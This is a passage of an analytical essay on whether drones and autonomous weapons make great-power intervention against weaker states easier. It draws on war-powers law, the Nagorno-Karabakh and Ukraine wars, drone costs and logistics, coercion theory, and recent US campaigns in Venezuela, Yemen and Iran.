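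Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, defended this position before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 28 June. He argued that the mission, the exposure of American forces, the risk of escalation and the military means were all limited. He drew on a 1975 letter in which government lawyers had described hostilities as exchanges of fire between American and opposing units. On that view, bombing an enemy who cannot shoot back may not count as hostilities, even if it kills many people.

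A Justice Department opinion of 1 April 2011 applied similar reasoning to Congress's constitutional power to declare war. It held that an operation normally counts as a war in this sense only if it is prolonged and substantial, which typically means "exposure of U.S. military personnel to significant risk". Government lawyers had thus made danger to American soldiers part of the test for whether Congress must approve starting an operation, as well as continuing it.

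The second Trump administration relied more heavily on distance. From 2 September 2025, American forces attacked boats in the Caribbean, and later the Pacific, that the government said were carrying drugs. As the 60-day limit approached, T. Elliot Gaiser, head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, told members of Congress that the strikes were not hostilities. The administration argued that the limit did not apply because drones carried out most of the strikes and the boats' crews were too far away to harm any American. The strikes had by then killed more than 60 people. Yet a month earlier, to justify the killings, the administration had told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels.

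These cases are the clearest evidence that sparing soldiers removes a restraint, because officials cited the soldiers' safety as a reason they didn't need permission. They are weaker evidence that the operations would otherwise have stopped. President Clinton bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 with crewed aircraft, and government lawyers argued that Congress had approved the campaign by funding it. In June 2011 the House of Representatives refused to authorise the Libyan operation but also refused to cut off its funds. Congress has rarely enforced the deadline, so presidents may need only a plausible argument for continuing past it, which they can make when they use drones.

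Autonomous weapons would extend the argument to operations on land, because robots could occupy a town without exposing any Americans to return fire. Such an occupation would be hard to describe as limited in mission and means, as Koh's version of the argument requires, but the 2025 reasoning might cover it.

### Do states with drones fight more?

Between January 2009 and the end of 2015 the United States carried out 473 counterterrorism strikes outside active war zones, according to official figures that Hurst (2016) cites in *Intervention and the Looming Choices of Autonomous Warfighting*. Hurst, an army reserve officer, knew of no American pilot who had died in these strikes. It is hard to imagine a president ordering 473 raids by ground troops in the same countries.

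But some of these strikes probably replaced other uses of force. President Bush sharply increased drone strikes in 2008, when the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan were losing public support, and Obama expanded them further while promising to bring troops home from both. A government that replaces an occupation with a bombing campaign uses force in more places but with fewer soldiers, so whether it has become readier to use force depends on which of these one counts.

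The American record also comes from a single, unusually active military power. A better test would compare many states before and after they acquired armed drones, and ask whether they began more disputes than similar states without them. The results would still be hard to interpret, because governments buy weapons when they expect to fight. Azerbaijan built up a drone fleet before its 2020 war with Armenian forces, but it had wanted the disputed land back since the 1990s. If states with drones did fight more, an existing wish to fight might explain both the drones and the fighting.

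The evidence Lin-Greenberg cites that drones make states readier to use force concerns the preferences of American presidents, officials and voters. It does not show that countries with drones start more disputes than countries without them. More than 80 countries now operate drones, but many use them only for surveillance, and few have used armed ones abroad for long. Comparisons between countries therefore offer only weak support for the claim, and the best evidence still comes from the United States and Israel.

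Some surveys of AI risk state the link more confidently than this evidence allows. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, write that "studies suggest" countries are more willing to start conflicts when they can rely on autonomous systems instead of troops. They cite only the paper by Simmons-Edler and colleagues, which argues for the link but presents no data on how often states start conflicts. Simmons-Edler and colleagues in turn support their claim that a force made up largely of machines makes invasion politically easier by citing a 2011 Marine Corps University paper on uncrewed ground vehicles and a 2023 think-tank report on a Pentagon drone programme. The prediction may be right, but nobody in this chain of citations has tested it by comparing what states do.

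### Strong and weak motives

Sceptics can reply that governments with a strong motive have long gone to war without drones. More than 70% of Americans supported the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and Walsh and Schulzke note that the Bush administration did not need drones to win that support. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 with a large conventional army and kept fighting after enormous losses. Leaders this determined would probably go to war whether or not they had autonomous weapons.

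The reply is much less persuasive for operations that leaders consider only moderately important. Few Americans could have said what was at stake in Yemen or Somalia, yet the United States attacked targets in both for years. It had ways other than drones to do so without endangering many of its own people. As Hurst's examples show, air and naval superiority had already allowed it to strike Afghanistan, Libya, Iraq, Serbia and Sudan without permission. Hurst therefore expects new autonomous weapons to threaten mainly the states that cruise missiles already threaten because they are too weak to hit back.

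Drones made strikes abroad easier to sustain. In August 1998, after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies, President Clinton ordered cruise missile strikes on targets in Sudan and Afghanistan that were over in a day. A missile fired from a ship is useful only against a target that will still be there when it lands, whereas a drone can watch a house for hours, wait for the right person to arrive and return the next day. This allowed the United States to move from occasional retaliation to a campaign lasting many years.

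## Would robots help an invader defeat a weaker state's army?

A great power can usually beat a much weaker state's army quickly, even without robots. American-led forces entered Iraq on 20 March 2003 and took Baghdad on 9 April. By 1 May, when President Bush declared an end to major combat, about 140 American and 33 British service members had died. Carl Conetta, a defence researcher, estimated Iraq's losses at 7,600 to 10,800 fighters. In Afghanistan, the Taliban government fell about two months after American bombing began in October 2001. About a dozen American service members died that year, several of them in accidents. Afghan militias did most of the ground fighting, while a few hundred CIA officers and special forces soldiers directed air strikes for them.

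Robots could have improved little on these campaigns. Roughly 4,500 American service members died in Iraq and 2,460 in Afghanistan, but only about 3% of the deaths in Iraq and 0.5% of those in Afghanistan came while defeating the regular armies. If robots had taken Baghdad without any American deaths and soldiers had then occupied the country as before, the United States would still have lost about 4,360 people there.

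But leaders decide whether to invade before they know how many soldiers they will lose. In early 2003 American planners worried about chemical weapons and a street-by-street battle for Baghdad, and robots would have made both less frightening. Robots might also matter more against states that great powers have not invaded because the army or the terrain would cause too many losses. Iran, for example, has nearly four times Iraq's area and more than three times the population Iraq had in 2003. Whether robots would help there depends on whether they favour the attacker or the defender, and the evidence from recent wars is mixed.

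### Nagorno-Karabakh: the stronger side's drones

On 27 September 2020 Azerbaijan attacked to recover Nagorno-Karabakh, a region that other countries recognise as Azerbaijani but that Armenian forces had held since the 1990s. It won in 44 days. Videos of its drones destroying Armenian tanks persuaded many commentators that tanks were obsolete. Azerbaijan was already the stronger side, though. The two countries had spent about the same on defence in 2000, but by 2020 Azerbaijan was spending $2.2 billion a year and Armenia $638 million.

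Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022), in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, explain the result as a contest between hiding and finding. Since the 1960s, radar and guided missiles have become so good that each side can usually destroy what it finds. Aircraft therefore try to evade radar, and missile batteries try to spot them without revealing their own position. This is hard for the batteries because a radar has to transmit to detect aircraft, and the enemy can use its signal to locate it.

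Azerbaijan exploited this weakness in four steps:

1. It converted old An-2 propeller planes to fly by remote control and sent them over Armenian positions as bait.
2. Armenian crews switched on their radars to track the planes, which revealed where the radars were.
3. Missiles that home in on radar signals, and loitering munitions, destroyed the radars, while Turkish equipment jammed those that still worked.
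4. Armed drones then hunted tanks, trucks and guns with little to stop them.

Azerbaijan destroyed about 60 Armenian air defence systems in the opening phase of the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war. Most of Armenia's systems were Soviet designs from the 1960s and 1970s, and some could not reach the Turkish-made TB2 drones even when they detected them. Armenian troops also moved in large groups, in the open and in daylight, and lost about a third of their tanks. Some of the same types of drone had fared worse in Libya and Syria, against better air defences. Late in the war, newer Russian jammers and missiles brought down some Azerbaijani drones, but there were too few of these defences to change the outcome.

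The battle that ended the war was an infantry fight. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces soldiers walked for five days through forests and ravines to reach the hilltop town of Shusha, which about 2,000 Armenians defended. Fog had grounded the drones, so the attackers fought tanks in the streets with rocket-propelled grenades, portable missiles and artillery support. Armenia gave in once the town fell. About 2,900 Azerbaijani and 3,800 Armenian soldiers died in the war, so Azerbaijan took heavy losses despite its drones.

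Calcara and colleagues argue that drones mostly help the side that is already better at hiding its own forces and finding the enemy's, because drones need the support of jammers, radars and skilled crews. A weaker state with old air defences will probably lose this contest, but it would probably also lose to crewed aircraft, as Iraq did. Drones therefore add less to the power of the United States than to that of a smaller state such as Azerbaijan, which lacks a large modern air force. If so, robotic weapons could increase the number of states able to intervene.

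The theory covers large drones that fly at medium altitude for many hours. Russia's layered air defences have made these drones very vulnerable in Ukraine, where a Ukrainian pilot quoted in Lawfare put the chance of losing an American Gray Eagle at 90%. The small drones that now dominate the war fly much lower, and they cost so little that their owners expect to lose them.

### Ukraine: the weaker side's drones

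Ukraine had few of these small drones when it stopped Russia's drive on Kyiv in early 2022. Its output rose from about 5,000 drones in 2022 to a projected 7 million in 2026, according to the Irregular Warfare Center's *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine Drone War*. A Hoover Institution essay attributes Ukraine's survival to tactical skill and operational competence, which must be largely right for at least the first months.

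Drones have mattered much more since. A Carnegie Endowment (2026) discussion put their share of all casualties in the war at about 70%. Zagorodnyuk (2026), a former Ukrainian defence minister, writes in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* that drone units make up 20% of Ukraine's force and cause over 80% of enemy casualties. On those figures, drone units inflict about sixteen times as many casualties per person as the rest of the force, though they depend on the others to hold the line. These estimates may give drones too much credit because drones film their hits and shells do not.

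The typical weapon is a first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers into the target using video from its camera. The military analyst Michael Kofman says in Hvylya's *15 soldiers per kilometer* that the zone these drones cover sometimes extends 15 to 25 kilometres from the front line. An attacker who gathers vehicles there usually loses them before reaching the enemy's infantry, so Russia now attacks mainly with groups of a few soldiers, who advance slowly. Zagorodnyuk concludes that the technology favours defence, at least for now.

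This seems to conflict with what happened in Nagorno-Karabakh, where drones helped the attacker. Zagorodnyuk argues that the sky now has layers, and that an air force can control one without controlling the others. Militaries contest the upper layers with jets and long-range missiles, while small drones fly tens or hundreds of metres above the ground. Armenia lost the upper layers and had little to fight with in the lowest one. Ukraine has kept Russian jets from flying freely over its territory, but a state that could not do this might still make the lowest layer dangerous for an invader.

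Justin Bronk, a British air power specialist, disputes how widely the lesson from Ukraine applies. In Foreign Affairs in December 2025, he argued that small drones matter so much there because neither side has air superiority and neither has been able to manoeuvre with large armoured forces since mid-2023. An American invasion would start with bombing, which would destroy drone factories and depots but be less effective against a few people in a cellar with a van full of drones. Iran launched large numbers of long-range drones at American forces and their allies in the Middle East this year, and Zagorodnyuk notes that these often exposed the limits of advanced air defences. But they came from deep inside a large country, so we can't tell from these attacks whether short-range crews near a front line would survive American bombing. In *“We Fight Differently” Is Not a Plan*, Andreasen (2026)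 draws on time spent living in Kyiv and watching Ukrainian drone use, and expects the US Army to struggle in this kind of fight.

Ukraine is also unusually strong for a "weaker state". It had about 40 million people, an arms industry and enormous foreign aid, and few likely targets of intervention have any of these. Those countries could still copy Ukraine's drones. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, found that neither Russia nor Ukraine had gained a decisive edge, partly because many drone parts are commercial, so each side quickly copied what the other invented.

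### Does skill matter more than weapons?

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, argued in *Military Power* (2004) that victory depends mainly on how armies use their weapons, which he calls "force employment". Since the First World War, successful armies have spread out, used cover, moved in small groups while other troops fired to keep the enemy's heads down, and combined infantry, tanks and artillery. These tactics greatly reduce the damage that even very accurate weapons can do. Calcara and colleagues built their theory of air warfare on this idea.

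Biddle's *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (Military Times, 2023) compares losses in the current war with those in earlier wars. Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half of their initial tanks in a year and a half. Germany, which kept building new tanks, lost 113% of its opening stock in 1943 and 122% in 1944, and few people called the tank obsolete then. Biddle also estimated that Ukraine's artillery had caused about eight Russian casualties per hundred rounds, compared with three in the Second World War and two in the First, and saw this as the continuation of a long, slow trend.

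The tank comparison is persuasive, but the artillery one is weaker. Biddle assumed that artillery caused 85% of Russian casualties and relied on Ukraine's own count of them. Even on those figures, an increase from three to eight is not small. The article also dates from August 2023, before drones overtook artillery as the main killer. Biddle's account of how armies adapt has held up better. Soldiers on both sides have responded to drones by dispersing and hiding, as they once did to machine guns, and the front has moved slowly. An analyst quoted in RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* attributes Ukraine's recent improvement partly to drones but much more to using them together with infantry and artillery. Rivero (2026), in *The Illusion of the Drone Dome*, likewise expects better use of forces, rather than new technology, to make manoeuvre possible again.

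Biddle and Zagorodnyuk disagree about whether drones are a revolution and about the value of training, but on either account an invader who drives columns of vehicles at a prepared enemy is likely to fare badly. If Biddle is right, a skilled invader could still, with or without robots, beat an army that bunches up in the open, as Armenia's did. A weak state could then protect itself quite cheaply by teaching its soldiers to hide.

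### Ground robots in 2026

Drones destroy vehicles and kill soldiers, but an invader also has to take ground, which usually means sending infantry. Ukraine offers the best evidence of how much of that work machines can do. Its ground robots, mostly small remote-controlled vehicles, completed 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to defence ministry figures in Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026).

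In Ukraine, ground robots mainly replace porters and ambulance crews. Bidochko (2026) reports in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* that in the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a battalion of ground robots, about 95% of the robots' tasks are logistics or evacuation and 2% are combat. The brigade's robots delivered 30 tons of supplies in January 2025 and 300 tons in one month a year later. Carrying ammunition and water the last few kilometres to a trench is among the most dangerous jobs on the front, so the robots probably save many lives without taking any territory.

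Some robots fight without infantry beside them. In July 2026 an uncrewed boat landed a ground robot on Kinburn Spit, a Russian-held strip of coast, where it fired at targets with a remotely operated machine gun that had AI-assisted targeting. Special forces had raided the spit in person two years earlier. In November, Ukraine sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with no soldiers, and Russian drones defeated them (Axe, 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*). Axe thinks the next 28 might get through, because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands.

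Both sides in Ukraine lose many ground robots. To rescue one soldier who had been trapped near Russian positions for 33 days, Ukraine sent seven robots, and only the last survived the trip. Ukraine says its forces hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, but its General Staff lists only 3,213 since 2022 (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The larger figure may include robots that Russia repaired or that Ukraine hit twice. Estimating a robot's average lifespan would also require knowing how many robots Russia sent out and how often.

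In *Will Fearless and Tireless Robots Lead to More Terrifying Wars?*, Salinas (2024) expects fighting robots to do far better than this eventually. Salinas, an American army officer who led soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan, argues that human attacks usually stall because people become frightened, exhausted or busy with their wounded, long before the unit has lost its ability to fight. Robots would drive past their own wrecks and keep attacking. This would be a real advantage, but it would help defenders too, since their robots would hold a trench until the last one was destroyed. Attacking robots would also still have to get through drones and mines. If each robot has a 10% chance of reaching the enemy trench, about three out of 28 will arrive, and an army that wants 30 there must send 300. No commander could ask soldiers to accept such losses, but one could send that many robots if they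 were cheap enough.

Autonomous targeting is less developed than remote control. In April 2026 Zagorodnyuk described fully autonomous weapons as immature and often disappointing in battle, and said human pilots and planners still supplied most of the intelligence behind drone warfare. Better software could change this quickly, and would help most where jamming cuts the link between pilot and drone. But software will not repair a broken track, clear a mine or change a battery under fire. For now, people launch, load, recover and fix the machines, and infantry clear buildings. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reports that machines hold more and more of Ukraine's front line. Guarding a position is easier for a machine than capturing one, which again favours the defender.

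### How cheap is cheap?

Drones vary enormously in price. These are rough public estimates.

| Weapon | Price each | Reach | Where the crew works |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person-view drone | $400–1,000 | 10–25 km | Near the front line |
| Shahed-type attack drone | $20,000–50,000 | 1,000–2,000 km | At a launch site far behind it |
| MQ-9 Reaper | About $30 million | About 1,900 km | At a ground station, sometimes on another continent |
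| F-35A crewed fighter | $80–100 million | About 1,100 km out and back | In the aircraft |

Cheap drones become expensive in the numbers a war requires. Ukraine uses up about 9,000 drones a day, according to the Hoover Institution. At $500 each, that would come to $4.5 million a day, or $1.6 billion a year, and some cost far more. A rich state could easily afford this, and many middle-income states could afford it too. Shooting such drones down can cost more than building them. Zagorodnyuk points out that when 19 Russian drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025, NATO spent far more on intercepting them than Russia had spent on the drones. An invader that has to protect ships, depots and airfields would face such costs every night.

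The largest hidden cost of flying drones is staff. *Not so remote drone warfare* (Jeangène Vilmer, 2021) cites an estimate that the US Air Force needs about 210 people, including pilots, camera operators, intelligence analysts and lawyers, to run a round-the-clock patrol of four Reapers. Four aircraft keep roughly one over the area at all times, while the others fly to or from it or undergo maintenance. Watching ten places continuously would therefore take about 40 aircraft, worth $1.2 billion, and 2,100 people.

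Autonomy could reduce the number of pilots and camera operators a force needs, and perhaps eventually the number of analysts. It would do less to reduce the need for mechanics, armourers, fuel crews and base guards. Most of these people work far from the fighting, so even a heavily staffed robotic force would suffer fewer casualties, but a government would still have to recruit, train and pay its staff.

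### Getting the robots there

The vast majority of drones in armed conflicts are radio-controlled. They have a limited range, and their crews have to be on the battlefield, Jeangène Vilmer notes. An invader 2,000 kilometres away can't launch drones with a 20-kilometre range from home, so it has to seize a beach, port or airfield and bring in its crews before it can use them. The defender's crews are already there, hidden in places they know and within range of the landing site.

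A single large cargo plane can carry 9,000 small drones, which would weigh 45 tonnes if each weighed 5 kilograms with its battery and warhead. The harder part is securing a runway and giving the crews power, shelter, workshops and protection. Longer-range drones avoid some of these problems, but they cost more. CNAS (2024) makes this point about Taiwan, where drones would need far more endurance than those used in Ukraine, Nagorno-Karabakh and Libya.

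Most states that have used armed drones abroad have therefore fought close to home. By mid-2021, ten of the 19 states with armed drones had launched strikes beyond their borders, but only the United States, Britain and France had done so from several thousand miles away. No part of Nagorno-Karabakh was more than 70 kilometres from Azerbaijan's border. Russia shares a long land border with Ukraine, but its drones did not bring it a quick victory.

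Agents can smuggle small drones within range of a distant target for a single surprise attack. In June 2025 Ukrainian agents hid small drones in trucks, drove them into Russia and used them to destroy bombers at air bases thousands of kilometres from the front. But an invasion needs a steady supply of drones, which agents could not smuggle in.

Distant invaders usually attack from a country next to the target, as the United States did from Kuwait in 2003. This gives the neighbour a veto. On 1 March that year, Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops open a northern front from its soil, and robots would have needed the same permission. The 4th Infantry Division, whose equipment was waiting on ships off the Turkish coast, had to go through Kuwait instead and missed the main battles.

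## Can strikes and raids force a weaker state to give in?

An intervener with robotic forces could attack a weaker state without invading it, keeping machines overhead or off its coast and doing damage until the government gives in. This would avoid the landings and supply lines that make conquest expensive, but the intervention would succeed only if the government chose to give in.

Coercion works only if the target chooses to comply, whereas force can take or destroy something without the target's consent. The United States did not ask Pakistan's permission to kill Osama bin Laden, and a missile can destroy a laboratory whatever its owner thinks. But for a government to stop enriching uranium for the next twenty years, it has to decide to stop and keep to that decision after the aircraft leave.

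A government will usually comply only if it:

1. understands what the intervener wants,
2. believes that refusing will bring harm,
3. expects that harm to be worse than giving in, and
4. believes that the harm will stop if it complies.

Better weapons make the harm more certain and more painful. They don't make the demand clearer, and they worsen Fearon's commitment problem by making it harder to believe that the harm will stop if the state gives in. Some demands are also much harder to accept than others. A ruler who stops attacking ships can stay in office, but one who steps down may lose everything, so a ruler may refuse to step down even under heavy bombing.

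### Are cheap threats believable?

Because a bluffer can also say that it will fight, many theorists hold that a threat is believable only if making it involves a sacrifice or risk that a bluffer would avoid. A state can meet this test by moving an army to the border, or by stationing a few hundred soldiers where an attack would certainly kill them, which strategists call a tripwire force. On this reasoning, threats to use machines are weak, and Gartzke makes a version of this argument when he says that machines reveal little resolve. Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain, a political scientist, argued in *Cheap Threats* (2016) that the United States struggles to coerce weak states partly because it has so greatly reduced its own sacrifices in war.

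Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford University, takes the opposite view. Zegart (2014) suggested that drones might coerce better than "boots on the ground", even though they put fewer troops at risk. Roll Call's *The Drone Debate* (2015) quotes her reason: "the true test of political resolve is not initiating combat but sustaining it". Zegart argues that America's enemies used to expect the public to eventually want its troops home. Drones do not "come back in coffins", so the United States could keep up the pressure and its enemies would gain nothing by waiting. Hinton uses almost the same image to argue that wars will start more often.

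Zegart developed the argument in a 2018 paper. According to Stanford News' *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*, the paper adds that drones make precise punishment nearly certain, which can affect an enemy's psychology, and that they change the relative costs of war. Zegart also surveyed 259 foreign military officers, whose answers suggested that costly signals are less convincing than theorists assume. This is fairly weak evidence, since officers answering a survey are not under attack. Zegart expected the advantage to be greatest against opponents without drones, and far fewer opponents lack them now.

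Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats*, an article on the website of the research organisation GovAI, offer a way to settle the dispute. They argue that a signal has to be costly only in proportion to the war it threatens. They then separate two kinds of relationship:

- **Unequal pairs.** The weak state cannot do serious damage to the strong state's society, so war would be cheap for the strong state. Moving machines to the border is enough to make its threat believable.
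- **Equal pairs.** Each state can do great damage to the other at home, whoever has the robots. A cheap deployment does not show that a state is willing to endure that damage, so it still has to put soldiers at risk.

Sterbenz and Trager also expect autonomy to lead strong states to threaten weaker ones more often over minor issues. Strong states will rely more on a reputation for carrying out threats, which can give both sides a reason to fight when they might otherwise have compromised. Quiet diplomacy may also work less well, because a state often shows that it is serious by taking a risk in negotiations, and a very strong state has little to lose if they fail. These predictions are theoretical. The main evidence Sterbenz and Trager give for the low risk to the attacker's personnel comes from remotely operated drones, with which the United States carried out 568 strikes between 2002 and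 2015 without losing a pilot.

Both sides of the dispute can be right, because threatening to bomb a country is different from threatening to invade it. Suppose a weak state thinks that its compliance could be worth anything from 0 to 100 to the intervener, all equally likely. On the same scale, the intervener's losses and expenses would be 5 for strikes and 60 for an invasion, and either would secure compliance. The weak state should then see a 95% chance that the intervener is willing to strike and a 40% chance that it is willing to invade. When the strikes begin, the weak state learns only that its compliance is worth more than 5, which raises the chance that the intervener is willing to invade to 42%. The threat of strikes was believable, but carrying it out gives a government that can survive them little reason to expect an invasion.

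### Drone strikes in Pakistan

Drones can watch for hours and strike precisely, so they seem ideal for fighting insurgents who hide among civilians and ambush soldiers, but they also have limits (Walsh 2018, *Is Technology the Answer*). Researchers have tested this most thoroughly in Pakistan, where American drones struck the tribal areas along the Afghan border more than 400 times between 2004 and 2018. The strikes targeted al-Qaeda, the Pakistani Taliban and groups fighting American troops in Afghanistan.

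Patrick Johnston and Anoop Sarbahi (2016) compared drone strikes and militant violence in Pakistan's tribal districts week by week from 2007 to 2011. They found that strikes were associated with fewer and less deadly militant attacks, and with fewer killings of tribal elders. They could not tell from their data whether the strikes also helped the militants recruit.

Asfandyar Mir and Dylan Moore (2019) measured a larger effect over a longer period. In the year before the drone programme expanded, the area it covered had about 21 insurgent attacks and 100 casualties a month. The programme was associated with 9 to 13 fewer attacks and 51 to 86 fewer casualties a month. Mir and Moore attribute much of the drop to fear, because militants who expect a strike avoid phones, vehicles and meetings, and so organise less. Mir (2018) also argues that strikes did much more damage from 2008, when the United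 States knew more about the local population and could act on intelligence faster.

These effects are large, but the CIA chose where and when to strike, and Pakistan's army was fighting the same groups, so it is hard to tell how much the drones contributed. The studies also measure violence, and a group can become less violent without agreeing to anything. American drones killed three successive leaders of the Pakistani Taliban, in 2009, 2013 and 2018. The 2013 strike killed Hakimullah Mehsud a day before a Pakistani delegation was due to invite the group to peace talks. The group is still fighting, and its attacks increased sharply after the Afghan Taliban retook Kabul in 2021. The Haqqani network was another frequent target, and its leader became Afghanistan's interior minister that year.

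In an article quoted in Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021), Kelly Grieco and J. Wesley Hutto argue that drones are very good at hurting terrorist groups but "poor instruments of coercion in counterterrorism", because it is hard to use them to communicate a clear threat and a believable promise to stop. In Pakistan, the United States refused for years to officially acknowledge its strikes, so it could hardly tell militants what they had to do to end them.

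### Venezuela: a raid and what followed

Three American campaigns since 2025 had larger aims than weakening a group.

| Campaign | Main aims | Means | Cost to the United States | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houthis, March–May 2025 | Stop attacks on shipping | Air and missile strikes | Over $1 billion, two fighter jets and seven Reapers | Truce covering American ships only |
| Venezuela, January 2026 | Seize President Maduro; gain access to oil | Bombing and a special forces raid | Seven wounded, after a five-month naval build-up | Maduro on trial; successor gives in on oil and prisoners; no election date |
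| Iran, since February 2026 | Change the government; end the nuclear programme; later, reopen the Strait of Hormuz | Air strikes and a naval blockade | 23 dead and $48.3 billion by late November | Government still in power; no permanent deal |

The Trump administration tried to coerce Nicolás Maduro before seizing him, but he stayed in office. It gathered warships in the Caribbean from August 2025, offered $50 million for his arrest, attacked boats it said were carrying drugs, and began intercepting oil tankers in December.

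Shortly after 2 a.m. on 3 January 2026, American aircraft bombed air defences across northern Venezuela while special forces attacked Maduro's compound in Caracas. Within two and a half hours they had captured Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores. About 80 people died, including 32 Cuban soldiers and intelligence officers. Maduro and Flores pleaded not guilty to drug charges in New York.

The rest of the government stayed in place. Vice-President Delcy Rodríguez, who denounced the raid as a kidnapping, took office as acting president two days later and then gave the United States much of what it wanted. Her government had released more than 600 political prisoners by early March. It also gave private companies control over the production and sale of oil, and accepted American control over much of its finances and foreign policy. Trump said the prisoner releases had helped prevent a second wave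 of attacks.

This is the most successful recent case of coercion from a distance, and it met all four conditions for compliance. Rodríguez knew what Washington wanted and had just seen what it could do. Above all, she could keep the presidency by complying. Maduro had no such option, which is probably why months of pressure on him had failed. Venezuela is also unusually easy to coerce because it depends on oil exports that a navy can stop. The United States has collected more than $13 billion from Venezuelan oil sales since the raid, and it decides when to pass the money on.

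The raid has so far not brought democracy to Venezuela. More than eight months later, Washington still considered the country unready for elections (Rey Maté, 2026, *Sin elecciones a la vista*). On 29 October Rodríguez promised a vote run by a renewed electoral authority but set no date (Martinez, 2026, *Venezuela Promises Vote but Names No Date*). She also ruled out holding it soon (Semana, 2026, *Delcy Rodríguez promete elecciones en Venezuela*). This could still change, because the opposition leader, María Corina Machado, has returned from exile, and the government and opposition began talks in August.

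Drones could have bombed the air defences or killed Maduro, but no existing machine could have brought him out alive.

### The Houthis: a narrow concession

The Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that controls Yemen's capital and much of the north, attacked more than 190 ships between late 2023 and March 2025, saying they were supporting the Palestinians. On 15 March 2025 Trump began a much heavier bombing campaign than the American and British strikes of the previous year, and promised "overwhelming lethal force" until the attacks stopped. The regional commander, General Michael Kurilla, had proposed eight to ten months of strikes. Trump gave the campaign 30 days to show results.

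The American strikes ended after 52 days, when Oman arranged a truce. The United States had hit more than 1,000 targets. The monitoring group Airwars estimated that the strikes had killed 224 civilians, and the Pentagon estimated 153. Under the truce, the Houthis stopped attacking American ships, but not Israel or ships they linked to Israel. In July 2025 they sank two merchant ships within a few days. They are now fighting a new offensive in Yemen. In November 2026 they claimed attacks on a Saudi oil refinery and Riyadh's financial district, according to The Delaware Dispatch's *270 days, 23 U.S. dead, 2 carriers* (2026).

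Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had privately described the campaign's aims as restoring freedom of navigation and re-establishing deterrence. By that standard it mostly failed. The Houthis made a concession that mattered little to them, kept their weapons and territory, and continued their war with Israel.

The campaign also casts doubt on the idea that the United States can keep bombing for as long as it takes. Trump stopped it within two months, even though no American had died in it. The Houthis had reason to expect the strikes to hurt, but they had already survived years of bombing by a Saudi-led coalition. They also shot down seven Reapers, worth roughly $210 million, which reduced the advantage of having no crew at risk. Cheap autonomous drones would have made a longer campaign more affordable, and Kurilla might then have had the eight months he planned for. It is hard to say whether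 the Houthis would have conceded more, since they build many of their weapons underground.

### Iran: strikes against a government

The war against Iran began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli air strikes that killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. American forces hit about 6,000 targets in the first two weeks, according to Noury (2026) in Army Times. The government did not fall. Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him and promised to avenge the dead.

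Iran could not stop the bombing, so it fired missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states that host American troops. It also blocked the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil, and this caused a worldwide fuel crisis. Iran's response resembles Gartzke's prediction that a side facing machines will look elsewhere for people to hurt, although Iran was mainly facing crewed aircraft.

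The two sides have repeatedly stopped and resumed fighting. They agreed a ceasefire on 8 April, but talks failed and the United States blockaded Iran's ports five days later. A memorandum lifted both blockades in June, but fighting resumed in July. The memorandum lapsed on 17 August with no permanent deal in sight, according to Scripps News' *US-Iran 60-day ceasefire agreement expires with no permanent deal in sight* (2026). In November, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was "no need for major combat operations" because economic pressure was working, CBS News' *Trump says U.S. keeping Iran war at "status quo"* reported. The United States thus now relies more on a blockade than on bombing. Asked about the new year, Trump said only that the country would "see what happens". The Delaware Dispatch cites a New York Times report that he is considering another round of extensive strikes.

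In late October, the Pentagon put the cost of the Iran war at more than $47 billion, over 25% higher than its July estimate (Stewart, 2026, *US costs of Iran war rise to over $47 billion*). Three weeks later, a Pentagon nominee told senators the cost was $48.3 billion, excluding repairs to American bases in the region (EconoTimes, 2026, *Pentagon Nominee Says Iran War Has Cost U.S. $48.3 Billion*). Earlier official figures were too low. When the Pentagon's estimate was $25 billion, officials told CBS News that it left out damaged equipment and bases (*Iran war's true cost closer to $50 billion, not $25 billion*).

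Most Americans came to oppose the war even though 23 Americans died in nine months, very few for a war of this size. This suggests that casualties are not the main thing that turns voters against a war. In November the Republicans lost control of Congress, partly because of high fuel prices. The low death toll may still have given Trump more freedom. On 19 November the Senate rejected a war powers resolution on the conflict by 51 votes to 48.

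Iran is far weaker than the United States, but the two are not an unequal pair in Sterbenz and Trager's theory, which considers how much harm the target can do in return. Iran could not bomb American cities, but it could make Americans pay more for petrol. Cheaper weapons do not reduce that cost, and a longer campaign increases it. The United States also had only limited numbers of LUCAS, a cheap attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed, because it had entered service in 2025, according to *Iran War Cost Estimate Update* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. A large autonomous force might do better at hunting mobile launchers and clearing mines. But it would still need bases or ships within range, and Iranian strikes killed the first seven Americans to die in the war even though no American army had invaded Iran.

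### Which aims has distant force achieved?

Strikes and raids have worked best when the intervener did not need anyone to agree to anything, though the results do not always last. American bombers struck Iran's main nuclear sites in June 2025, and Trump said that they had "obliterated" the nuclear programme. Eight months later, he gave the same programme as one of his reasons for going to war.

Attacks from a distance have also won concessions from leaders who could accept the loss. The largest came in 1999, when Yugoslavia withdrew its forces from Kosovo after a bombing campaign in which NATO lost nobody in combat. Even after this success, NATO sent in a ground force of around 50,000 to hold territory and secure the result.

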